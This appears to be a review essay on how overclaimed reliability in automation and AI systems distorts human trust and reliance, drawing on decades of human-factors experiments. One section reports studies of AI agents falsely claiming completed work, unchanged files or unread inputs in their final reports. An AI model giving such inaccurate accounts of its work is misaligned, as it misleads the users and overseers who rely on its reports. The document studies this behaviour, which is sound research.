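# How early overclaiming by AI systems distorts later human trust calibration

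## Trust, reliance and overclaiming: what the words mean and how they are measured

Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes a system to be and how reliable it is. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, at first with operators of simulated industrial plants and now also with people who use AI models. An overclaim is a statement by a system or its maker that exaggerates the system's ability, certainty or completed work. It can upset calibration, and people who believe it tend to rely on the system too heavily until they find out it was exaggerated. The evidence on how their trust changes afterwards is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same names.

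Suppose an office buys a program that marks invoices as sound or faulty. The maker says it is right 90% of the time, but it is right only 75% of the time. A year later the maker replaces it with a version that is right 97% of the time. The first two figures come from *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers of the Georgia Institute of Technology told people that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, then had them work with it. The aid was actually right 75% of the time. The invoices are invented, as is the 97% replacement, which extends the example beyond the experiment.

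### Trust and reliance

The trust that clerks in that office may have in the program is an attitude. Lee and See, in their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and could hurt the person. Under this definition, a clerk who can see at a glance that an invoice is faulty has no need to trust anything, and neither does a clerk whose office loses nothing by a mistake.

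Reliance is what the clerk does, whether that is paying the invoice because the program approved it or checking it against the original order. Lee and See link trust to reliance in a sequence: beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which is trust, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. A clerk may trust the program but still read the invoice because starting the program takes longer, or may accept its verdicts despite distrusting it because the quarter ends that day.

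People can rely on automation too much, or they can neglect or underuse it. Parasuraman and Riley gave these errors their usual names, misuse and disuse, in 1997. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

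### The calibration gap

If belief and performance are both percentages, one subtraction shows how far apart they are:

calibration gap = believed reliability − actual reliability

Misuse is more likely when the gap is positive, and disuse when it is negative. In the invoice office, the gap changes sign over time, and its size depends on how the clerks react to the errors they encounter.

| Stage | Believed | Actual | Gap (points) |
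|---|---|---|---|
| The program arrives and the clerks believe the maker | 90% | 75% | +15 |
| The clerks learn its true record | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Or: they overreact to its errors | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| The new version arrives and they expect the old record | 75% | 97% | −22 |
| Or: they expect the record as they wrongly remember it | 60% | 97% | −37 |

The harm from a gap between believed and actual accuracy depends on what is at stake. If checking an invoice always exposes a wrong verdict, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. A clerk who believes the 90% figure sees a 10% chance of error, so he checks only invoices where a mistake would cost more than ten times as much as the check. If the program is right 75% of the time, the threshold should be four times. The clerk therefore wrongly skips the invoices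 between four and ten times, which is misuse. After the upgrade the threshold rises to about 33 times, but a clerk who still believes the 75% figure keeps checking everything above four times, which is disuse, though it can easily look like diligence.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence averaged 80%, people adopted its wrong advice more often than when it averaged an accurate 70% (a misuse rate of 41% against 28%). When it averaged 60%, they rejected its correct advice more often than at 70% (a disuse rate of 83% against 73%).

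Trust can be miscalibrated even when the average gap is zero. Suppose the program is right on 95% of printed invoices and 55% of handwritten ones, and the office receives equal numbers of each. A clerk who expects 75% accuracy on both kinds has the average right, but trusts the program 20 points too little on printed invoices and 20 points too much on handwritten ones. The clerk's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the system as a whole. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates better performance from worse. Someone with poor resolution would trust a program that is right 75% of the time almost as much as one that is right 97% of the time.

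### Three kinds of overclaim, and how soon each comes to light

A maker's claim about capability, such as the 90% on the invoice program, concerns a long run of cases, so no single error refutes it, but repeated errors can count heavily against it. A wrong verdict is two and a half times as likely from a 75% program as from a 90% one, while a right verdict is only slightly less likely (75 to 90). For a clerk comparing the two rates, one error therefore offsets about five correct verdicts. After 32 invoices with eight errors, the evidence favours 75% by about 19 to 1. A few days' work could settle the matter if the clerk learns which verdicts were wrong, but if that information comes months later or never, the claim can go unrefuted indefinitely.

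Stated confidence is how certain a system says it is about an answer, in numbers or in words. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) explains that this confidence is well calibrated when it equals the probability that the answer is correct. One wrong answer given as "80% sure" does not show that a system overclaims, because one in five such answers should be wrong. The user has to keep a tally, and by the same arithmetic as before, it takes roughly a hundred answers to tell 70% accuracy from 80% at odds of 20 to 1. It is therefore not very surprising that only 26% of the people who worked with Li and colleagues' overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers disclosed the miscalibration and also showed people after each answer whether it was right, and the share rose to 74%. Because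 they made both changes at once, the result cannot show how many people would have noticed from feedback alone.

The newest kind of overclaim comes from AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps and then report the result. An agent may report work that it has not done. A single check can be enough to expose the falsehood, but a user who believes the report has less reason to check. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agent failures, found that 10.3% of the accounts involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

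Some of these reports pass a casual check. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent passed 225 tests and announced that it was done, but it had delivered the code to the wrong copy of the project. A user who looked only at the tests would have found nothing wrong. Skipped reading is even harder to spot, because a user must go through the agent's log or redo the reading to catch it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of the incomplete runs ended in a report that hid the omission or contradicted it. A report's wording offers some guidance about where to look. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine reports that the record did not support claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial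 completion or failure.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) catalogued thirty measures and found that researchers most often use rating scales they wrote themselves, often a single question such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" The most used published scale is a checklist of 12 statements from 2000, some about reliability and integrity, others about deception and harm. It has a known bias towards positive answers, but it seems to work for current technology. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for generative AI, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2025 that scores on both the 12-item scale and a three-item short form change when researchers vary how trustworthy an AI application is.

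However, a trust score of five out of seven can't be compared directly with a reliability of 75%, so rating scales can show whether trust rose or fell but not whether it matches the system's reliability. To measure that match, researchers ask people to estimate how often the system is right. Kohn and colleagues caution against treating this estimate as the whole of trust, since it covers only competence. Participants may not make that distinction themselves. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's verdicts on skin lesions, using separate sliders for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The three sets of answers were strongly correlated, with correlations between .87 and .93.

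Dhuliawala and colleagues used bets to measure trust. They showed each participant 60 answers from a simulated AI, asked whether each was correct, and let the participant stake up to ten cents on that judgement. They preferred bets to ratings because what people report differs from what they do, and because the risk of a loss makes people think. The stake is an imperfect proxy for trust, since a participant who feels certain that the AI is wrong may also bet the full ten cents. A high bet can therefore reflect a good understanding of the system more than trust in it.

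### How researchers measure reliance and vigilance

Researchers usually measure reliance by having a person answer alone, see the system's answer, and then decide whether to revise. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changes their first answer, and the agreement fraction is the share in which their final answer matches the system's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and pointed out that neither measure shows whether the person was right to follow the system. To assess that, researchers count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance).

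A stricter method excludes cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because someone who independently makes the same mistake as the system has not relied on it. It then measures how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis also note that research has rarely followed reliance over time, which is a serious limitation for studying what happens after a system disappoints its users.

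Vigilance is how often and how carefully a person checks. Researchers count the checks, sometimes adding a penalty to each one, such as a 30-second delay, so that people have to decide whether checking is worthwhile. They also use eye trackers to record how long people look at the part of the screen or dashboard where the automation works. People usually look more when they trust the automation less. In automated driving, researchers record whether and how quickly the driver takes over. A slow takeover suggests that the driver had stopped watching, although Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response times as mixed.

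Trust ratings and behaviour can diverge. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found this when comparing how fast each rises with a system's reliability. People may rely on a system they don't trust because they are busy, or check one they trust completely because they are bored. Kohn and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure together. When a study uses only one, its result should not be extended to the other, since trust may recover on a questionnaire while people still check the system more often than they did before.

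### Does the claim leave a mark of its own?

A program that gets a quarter of invoices wrong will lose some trust whatever its maker claimed. To test whether an early overclaim lowers trust further, a study has to compare clerks who were told 90% with clerks who were told the true figure, 75%. A negative gap after an upgrade to 97% accuracy is not enough evidence, because clerks who were told 75% would also be 22 points too low if they expected the new version to perform like the old one. The two groups might differ only once the maker truthfully claims 97%. Clerks who were given an honest figure the first time may believe the new one, while clerks who remember that the last figure was 15 points too high may subtract 15 points and expect 82%.

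There are two reasons to expect such a mark. Lee and See argue that trust depends on how well a system performs, how it works and what its designers intended it to do. An error is evidence about performance, but an overclaim can also look like evidence about motives. Lee and See cite research on managers in which trust suffered particularly when conduct did not match stated intentions. The same error rate can also lead to much larger losses after an overclaim, because a clerk who believed the 90% figure pays faulty invoices that a more sceptical colleague would have caught.

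However, experience may outweigh whatever people heard beforehand. In Ventura and colleagues' study, the particular cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction they received explained only about 3% more. But the introductions differed in their examples and in the limitations they disclosed, and none inflated the system's accuracy. Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested inflation directly by telling some people that a 75% reliable aid was 90% reliable and others that it was 60% reliable. After the first day, those told 90% judged its reliability roughly correctly, while those told 60% kept underrating it until the end of each experiment, the longer of which lasted four days. The groups differed little in how they used the aid. But the aid's reliability never changed, so the study did not test how people respond to a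 new claim about an improved aid.

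## 1987–1997: how operators reacted when automation failed

Much of the early research on failing automation took place in simulated factories, where an experimenter could make a pump fail on schedule and ask the operator about it minutes later. Nobody exaggerated what the pump could do, so these experiments show how an ordinary failure affects trust. Researchers need that baseline to isolate the effect of a false claim.

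### Trust in a pump and trust in a person

Bonnie Muir proposed in 1987 that people come to trust a machine much as they come to trust each other. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, traces the proposal to two theories about human relationships. In 1983 Barber had described trust as the expectation that the natural and social order will persist, that a partner is technically competent, and that the partner will honour a duty to put one's interests first. Two years later Rempel and colleagues described trust as growing in stages, in which people first find a partner's behaviour predictable, then come to see the partner as dependable by nature, and finally have faith in how the partner will act in new situations.

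Muir applied both theories to machines. An operator would first learn that a pump delivers the same flow at the same setting, later count on the pump system as a whole, and finally expect it to work under new conditions. In this scheme, an overclaim could inflate the expectation of competence and, once exposed, damage the expectation of responsibility.

Muir and Moray tested the scheme in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and published the results in 1996. In the version Jieun Lee later rebuilt, milk flows from a vat to a heater, and a valve sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, colder milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible and can run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

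Trust developed in the opposite order from the one Muir expected. Faith best predicted overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. If that is right, operators begin by trusting the automation more than their experience justifies, when they have little experience to weigh against a maker's claims. But the finding has not held up well. When Jieun Lee tested 12 male students on the rebuilt plant, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found that faith was not the best predictor.

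Muir and Moray also found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it. Operators used automation they trusted, and watched it less when they trusted it more. When they distrusted it, they did the job by hand. Their trust depended more on competence than on responsibility, but this may not hold for overclaims, because nobody had promised these operators more than the pump delivered.

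A later study, *The dynamics of trust*, tested the analogy by giving operators of a simulated process either an automated or a human partner. In its first experiment, the more operators trusted either kind of partner, the more tasks they handed over, but the link was weaker for the human. Losing an operator's trust could therefore reduce the work given to a machine more than the work given to a person.

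### A pump fault at trial 26 and another at trial 40

In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had operators run a pasteurisation plant of this kind for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rate their trust after each one. The pump developed faults at trials 26 and 40. During a fault it kept running, but its flow differed from the operator's setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.

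Trust fell as soon as a fault appeared. According to Jieun Lee's account of the experiment, it then began to recover even while a fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings, which means that they predicted each rating from its own past and from events in the plant. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, the model is:

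trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is a percentage of the best result that operator and automation could achieve together. Fault size is coded from 1 (15%) to 4 (35%), with 0 for no fault. An operator keeps a little over half of the trust from the previous trial, gains some for good performance on the current trial, and loses some for a current fault. The previous trust rating already includes the full loss of trust from the previous fault, and the positive term for that fault restores part of the loss once that trial is over.

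The equation includes only one earlier trial because adding older ones did not improve the fit. Moray later told Raeth and Reising that anything two or more trials back was just random noise. Every past event still affects the current rating, though, because each rating depends partly on the one before it. An event's weight shrinks by 43% with each trial.

The equation makes it possible to compare a single bad trial with a lasting fault. Suppose that performance is steady at 80% and trust has settled at 9.1. A fault of the largest size then appears, and performance drops to 60%. In the first case, the fault lasts one trial and performance recovers at once. In the second, the fault remains, but after two trials at 60% the operator learns to work around it, and performance climbs to 70% and then 80%.

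| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault appears | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 trial later | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 trials later | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 trials later | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 trials later | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 trials later | 9.0 | 4.9 |

The second case resembles what Lee and Moray observed, where trust fell sharply and then partly recovered while the fault was still present. In the equation, only better performance can produce that recovery. If the operator never learned to compensate and performance stayed at 60%, trust would fall to about 2.7. People who have learned to compensate for a flawed system may therefore report more trust in it even though the system has not improved.

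These numbers describe the plant and range of conditions that Lee and Moray tested, and should not be applied far beyond them. At steady 100% performance without faults, the equation gives a trust rating of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. The codes for fault size are also unevenly spaced, since the step from a 20% to a 30% fault counts the same as the step from 30% to 35%.

Still, Lee and Moray's equation implies that the effect of an overclaim fades quickly. If a maker's exaggeration raises an operator's trust by three points before the first trial and nothing else differs, the extra trust shrinks to 1.7 points after one trial and to 0.2 after five. A trial lasted about six minutes, so the effect would nearly disappear in half an hour. This fits the quick correction of an inflated figure in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, but not the lasting effect of a figure that was too low, because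 the equation has a trust deficit fading at the same rate.

A claim could also raise the penalty for a fault above 0.740, an effect this calculation leaves out. An operator who has heard that a pump never strays may take each fault as a broken promise. Lee and Moray did not test this.

Later studies of automated driving found that trust recovered more fully. Jieun Lee cites experiments in which drivers' trust returned in full, and one in which it kept rising with experience and dipped only just after the car had asked the driver to take over. Drivers may lose less trust after such a request than after a failure without warning, because the request tells them that the car has reached a limit.

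### Trust against self-confidence

Low trust does not always lead people to stop using a machine. In 1994 Lee and Moray added the other half of the comparison, which is how well operators think they could do the job by hand. Raeth and Reising write the resulting model as follows:

automatic share(t) = φ × automatic share(t−1) + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence)(t) + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × chance(t)

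The automatic share is the percentage of the work the operator leaves to the machine. The first term represents habit, because people tend to repeat what they did in the last trial. The second is the difference between the operator's trust in the machine and confidence in their own skill, and the third is the operator's general liking for automation. The weights add up to one.

Two operators who both trust the pump at 60% may therefore treat it differently. If one rates her own skill at 40% and the other rates his at 80%, the difference is +20 points for her and −20 for him. She will lean towards leaving the pump on automatic, and he will lean towards taking over. A researcher who looked only at their actions would wrongly conclude that she trusted the pump more.

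In John Lee's thesis, a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

The same loss of trust can also reduce a machine's share of the work by very different amounts. When Raeth and Reising adapted the model to fighter pilots, they chose a weight of 0.80 on the trust term for an experienced pilot and 0.33 for an inexperienced one, who lacks the confidence to take over and goes more by general attitude. If trust drops by 35 points and nothing else changes, the experienced pilot takes back 28% of the work and the inexperienced pilot less than 12%. The weights are assumptions, but they illustrate how novices who have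 lost trust in a system may keep relying on it because they see no better option. Their continued use is therefore poor evidence that a false claim did no harm.

### What a second and a seventh failure do

Lee and Moray's operators experienced only two faults, so the study doesn't show how people respond to repeated failures. Raeth and Reising tried to extend the equation to that case. They replaced the single previous trial with a weighted average over many past moments, so that an experienced pilot would remember further back than a novice. They also limited how far trust could recover, and lowered that limit as faults and danger accumulated.

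They then ran a simulated three-hour ground-attack mission with seven faults. The experienced pilot's trust fell to 45% at the first faults and 19% by the end, while the inexperienced pilot's fell to 42% and then 14%. Once the faults stopped, the inexperienced pilot regained 90% trust about 17 minutes sooner. With a long memory, good past experience thus softens the effect of each new failure, but accumulated failures also slow the return of trust.

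No pilot rated anything in this exercise, and the lower recovery after each fault comes largely from the ceiling that Raeth and Reising built in. They call the ceiling a conjecture with partial support from Victor Riley's experiments. But they also report that Riley found no loss of trust at the first failure, which conflicts with what Lee and Moray saw in their plant. Some people may see a first failure as bad luck and others as a warning, depending on what they expected and what they stood to lose.

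Riley also pointed out that people switch automation off quickly when it fails and back on slowly when it recovers. He reasoned that if a pilot can do the task by hand, the automation only saves effort, so its failure matters much more than its recovery. The delay in switching it back on need not reflect resentment or a mistaken belief about its reliability. Since 2017, researchers have measured a similar imbalance in trust itself by comparing the effects of single failures and single successes.

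### False alarms and disuse

Alarms can disappoint their users far more often than a pump can. Parasuraman and Riley held that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the hazard is. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a summary of their paper, says that operators misled too many times by an alarm ignore it, respond to it slowly or physically disable it.

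The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Imagine a detector that sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and in only 1% of safe ones, and suppose that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, and it sounds in 999 of those. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are true, or 9%. In general:

share of alarms that are true = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

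If the base rate, the share of situations that are dangerous, were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, half of the same detector's alarms would be true. Designers can also raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds. If this cut the hit rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 47% of alarms would be true at the base rate of one in 1,000, but the detector would miss ten in every 100 dangers instead of one.

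A maker could therefore advertise the first detector as 99% accurate without telling a lie, since it gives the right answer in 99,000 of the 100,000 situations. The people who work with it would find that ten out of every eleven alarms are false. Those who took the 99% to mean that an alarm is almost certainly real would feel misled, and for their trust the figure might as well have been an overclaim. (A detector that never makes a sound would be 99.9% accurate.)

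Whether ignoring such an alarm is a mistake depends on the stakes. By the rule that applied to the invoices, responding is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is more than about 11 times the burden of responding. A 9% chance of a collision between aircraft easily justifies a response, but a 9% chance of a paper jam may not. The term disuse fits only when people ignore alarms that are still worth answering, so a high rate of false alarms does not by itself prove disuse.

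Real alarm systems can produce numbers like these. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of alerts about converging aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in US centres handling aircraft en route. The estimates were based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. Road vehicles face a similar problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that practical limits on sensors make perfect detection hard to achieve, even with good radar and accurate algorithms.

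Ignoring alarms can contribute to accidents. In a *New York Times* report reposted by barfblog, Matthew Wald described a Washington subway crash that killed nine people, which investigators attributed partly to dispatchers who had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week. Wald also mentioned the Transocean oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, where someone had deliberately disabled an alarm for explosive gas months before the accident there. Such cases show that people ignore and disable alarms, but not how often, because ignoring a false alarm leads to no investigation.

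Parasuraman and Riley also described cases in which operators could not act on their distrust. They called it "abuse" when designers or managers automate a task without regard for how people will perform the rest of the job. In one of their cases, a management policy against manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision of transit trains. The managers trusted the automation too much, and a more sceptical driver could not have corrected their mistake. The same can happen when a company buys a system because of an exaggerated claim and makes its staff use it.

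### Air traffic controllers and the boy who cried wolf

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, trace the term to Breznitz's 1983 work and explain that the effect can undo the benefit of having an alarm. They cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm outperforms a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

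Yet the effect is less general than the fable suggests. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at the centres with the highest rates did not respond more slowly. They left more alerts without a response, but there was no sign that these were true alerts.

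A conference version of the work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covered five facilities and 497 alerts and reached the same conclusion. It also found no link between the rate of false alerts and how often aircraft came too close to each other.

The controllers' own view of the traffic probably explains much of this. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so they had already seen the conflict. A controller with a radar screen can quickly tell a false alert from a true one and has little need to trust the alarm. When a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with its alerts less. Dispatchers or nurses who cannot check an alarm so easily have to judge it by its record, so a history of false alarms should reduce their trust more. Wickens and colleagues accept that false alarms cause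 cry-wolf behaviour in health care and in the monitoring of systems.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined. That figure does not by itself establish disuse, because a controller who has already turned the aircraft away, or who can see that the alarm is false, has no need to respond.

### Complacency after long success

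People learn much less from dangers that automation misses than from its false alarms, because a false alarm interrupts them and a miss gives no signal. This is one reason people can come to rely too much on the same automation that annoys them in other situations. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence that such overreliance makes people worse at catching failures.

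In one experiment, participants had to notice when an automated monitoring system failed. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a summary that covers the same line of flight-simulator research, reports that people caught more than 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored without automation. They caught far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had other tasks to do.

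Complacency depended on having other tasks. When participants only had to watch the automation, they detected failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. People with several jobs have to divide their attention, and it is sensible to take it away from the part that seems to be working, so complacency is probably not simple laziness or naive faith. But they take away too much attention, or do not bring it back in time.

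Failures do not necessarily put people on their guard. The automation with constant reliability also failed, which is how Parasuraman and colleagues could measure who noticed. People can come to expect failures at a steady rate, whereas a change in the rate reminds them that past reliability is an uncertain guide to future reliability. People may therefore miss errors more easily when a system's error rate is stable than when it varies, even though a stable rate makes it easier to calibrate trust.

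*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information, so that people miss problems the system has not flagged or follow wrong advice. The review found this bias in both groups too, and reported that training and instructions did not prevent it.

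### When an early failure makes people more careful

The plant experiments suggest that distrust might counteract complacency. Operators in John Lee's final experiment monitored distrusted automation more often, and Muir and Moray found the same relationship between trust and monitoring. Vigilance should therefore rise after a failure that lowers trust and fall during a long run of success. In that limited sense, a disappointing start can protect people later, including from mistakes an improved system still makes.

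The protection may be brief. If monitoring simply follows trust, and trust recovers from a one-trial fault as in Lee and Moray's equation, most of the extra care would be gone after a trial or two. It would last longer if the faults continued or if people remembered them longer than those operators did. An operator who spends more time checking the pump also has less attention for the heater, and that time is largely wasted if the pump no longer fails.

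An early failure can make people more cautious only if they notice it, and the less they already check, the less they notice. Suppose an automated gauge gives 200 readings, of which 10 are wrong. An operator who checks 80% of them will find about eight errors, and one who checks 10% will find about one. If both count every unchecked reading as correct, the first will estimate the gauge's reliability at 96% and the second at 99.5%, when it is really 95%. The second operator could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she found by the readings she checked, which would give one in 20, but her estimate would then rest on a single error.

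If an overclaim convinces people that a gauge is almost perfect, they check few of its readings and find few errors, so their experience seems to confirm the claim. Their trust may stay high for a long time and then collapse when an error is too serious to overlook. Sceptics who checked from the start would have found the errors early and been only slightly surprised by each one.

Parasuraman and Riley recommended occasionally returning an automated task to the operator for a short time, a remedy that does not depend on a failure or on anyone's distrust. In their simulator research, people who had briefly done the task by hand monitored the automation better when it resumed.

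## 2001–2015: high expectations and the first visible error

Lee and Moray's operators had ten training trials to learn what their pump could do. People without such practice have to rely on assumptions, and many assume that a machine will hardly ever be wrong. From about 2000, psychologists tested whether this assumption makes each visible error more damaging to trust.

### Expecting 14 errors in 200 slides

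*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes the task used in much of this work. Students viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for three quarters of a second each. About half the slides showed a soldier in camouflage. A program called a contrast detector also reported whether it had detected a soldier.

Before the students began, the researchers told half of them that they would get the detector's verdicts and the other half that they would get the previous participant's. They told everyone that the aid was not perfect. On average, the students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% accuracy) and the person to make about 46 (77%).

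If the aid then makes 30 errors, students who think it is a machine see about twice as many errors as they expected, while those who think it is a person see a third fewer than they expected.

In 2002 the group explained such reactions by a "perfect automation" schema, the belief that machines perform almost flawlessly, which makes their errors easy to notice and remember. The name somewhat overstates the belief, since people expected an error every 14 slides. The researchers inferred the schema to reconcile two results, that students rated automated aids above human ones but underused the automated aids more.

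Farmers in one study behaved as the schema predicts. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people operated a simulated farm vehicle with an alarm that warned of deer. They had to press a key to see the view from the cab, so each press was a check on the alarm. One version of the alarm missed some deer but almost never gave a false warning. Most non-farmers came to rely on its warnings by the second half hour, but at least 70% of the farmers kept checking them to the end.

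Sanchez suggested that farm machinery seldom errs unless it is broken, so the farmers may have taken any error as a sign of permanent damage. They may also have been thinking of the consequences of a collision at harvest time. The experiment included only 20 farmers and measured neither belief, so both explanations remain possible.

Explaining why a system makes errors can reduce the loss of trust they cause. In three studies published by Dzindolet's group in 2003, students at first considered a soldier-detection program trustworthy, but after watching it err they distrusted even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might err. A program that looks for contrasts can mistake a patch of shade for a soldier, and people who know this can attribute an error to the method. However, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the program did not deserve them. Knowing why a system fails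 does not tell people how often, so a maker with a plausible excuse could keep trust higher than the system's record warrants.

### Whose answers people bet on

High expectations did not always make students rely on the detector. It mattered whether they saw its verdict before or after giving their own.

When students saw the detector's verdict first, they answered wrongly on 27% of the slides where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse. Misuse did have the higher rate, but a good detector is seldom wrong, so disuse can still cause more errors in total. If the same rates applied to a detector that was right on 180 of 200 slides, students would make about five errors when it was wrong and 23 when it was right.

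In other experiments, students answered first and then saw the detector's verdict. At the end, they could earn $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides, and they had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

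Choosing one's own answers over a more accurate aid's may cost very little. If a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 20, ten slides would earn $4.00 on average with the student's answers and $4.50 with the aid's. Many people might give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work. In one experiment, only 23% of the students said they chose their own answers because they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt morally obliged to rely on their own answers, a reason more common among students with a human aid (44%) than among those with the automated detector (17%). Some of this apparent distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's.

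All these students had seen the detector's verdicts, so the 81% cannot show how many of them its errors had put off. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey compared people who had seen an algorithm perform with people who had not, in the paper that made the term "algorithm aversion" widely known. Participants bet on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Beforehand, some had seen the algorithm make forecasts, some the person, some both and some neither. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

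Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite in 2019, and called it "algorithm appreciation". In their experiments, people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experts in forecasting.

These findings are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants took advice without learning how accurate it was, so, like the students who expected 93% accuracy before seeing any slides, they had not yet been disappointed. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned away from the algorithm after seeing its errors. Enthusiasm for a new AI product is therefore poor evidence that its users have calibrated their trust, because they may not have seen it fail yet.

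### Errors that a person would not have made

People also judge an error by whether they would have made it themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to look for targets with an automated aid that failed either on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

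One possible reason is that people notice easy errors more often than difficult ones. Imagine two aids that are each 90% accurate, making ten errors in 100 trials, and a user who recognises every easy error but only one in five difficult ones. If all ten errors are difficult, the user notices two and estimates the aid's accuracy at 98%. If five are easy and five are difficult, the user notices six and estimates it at 94%.

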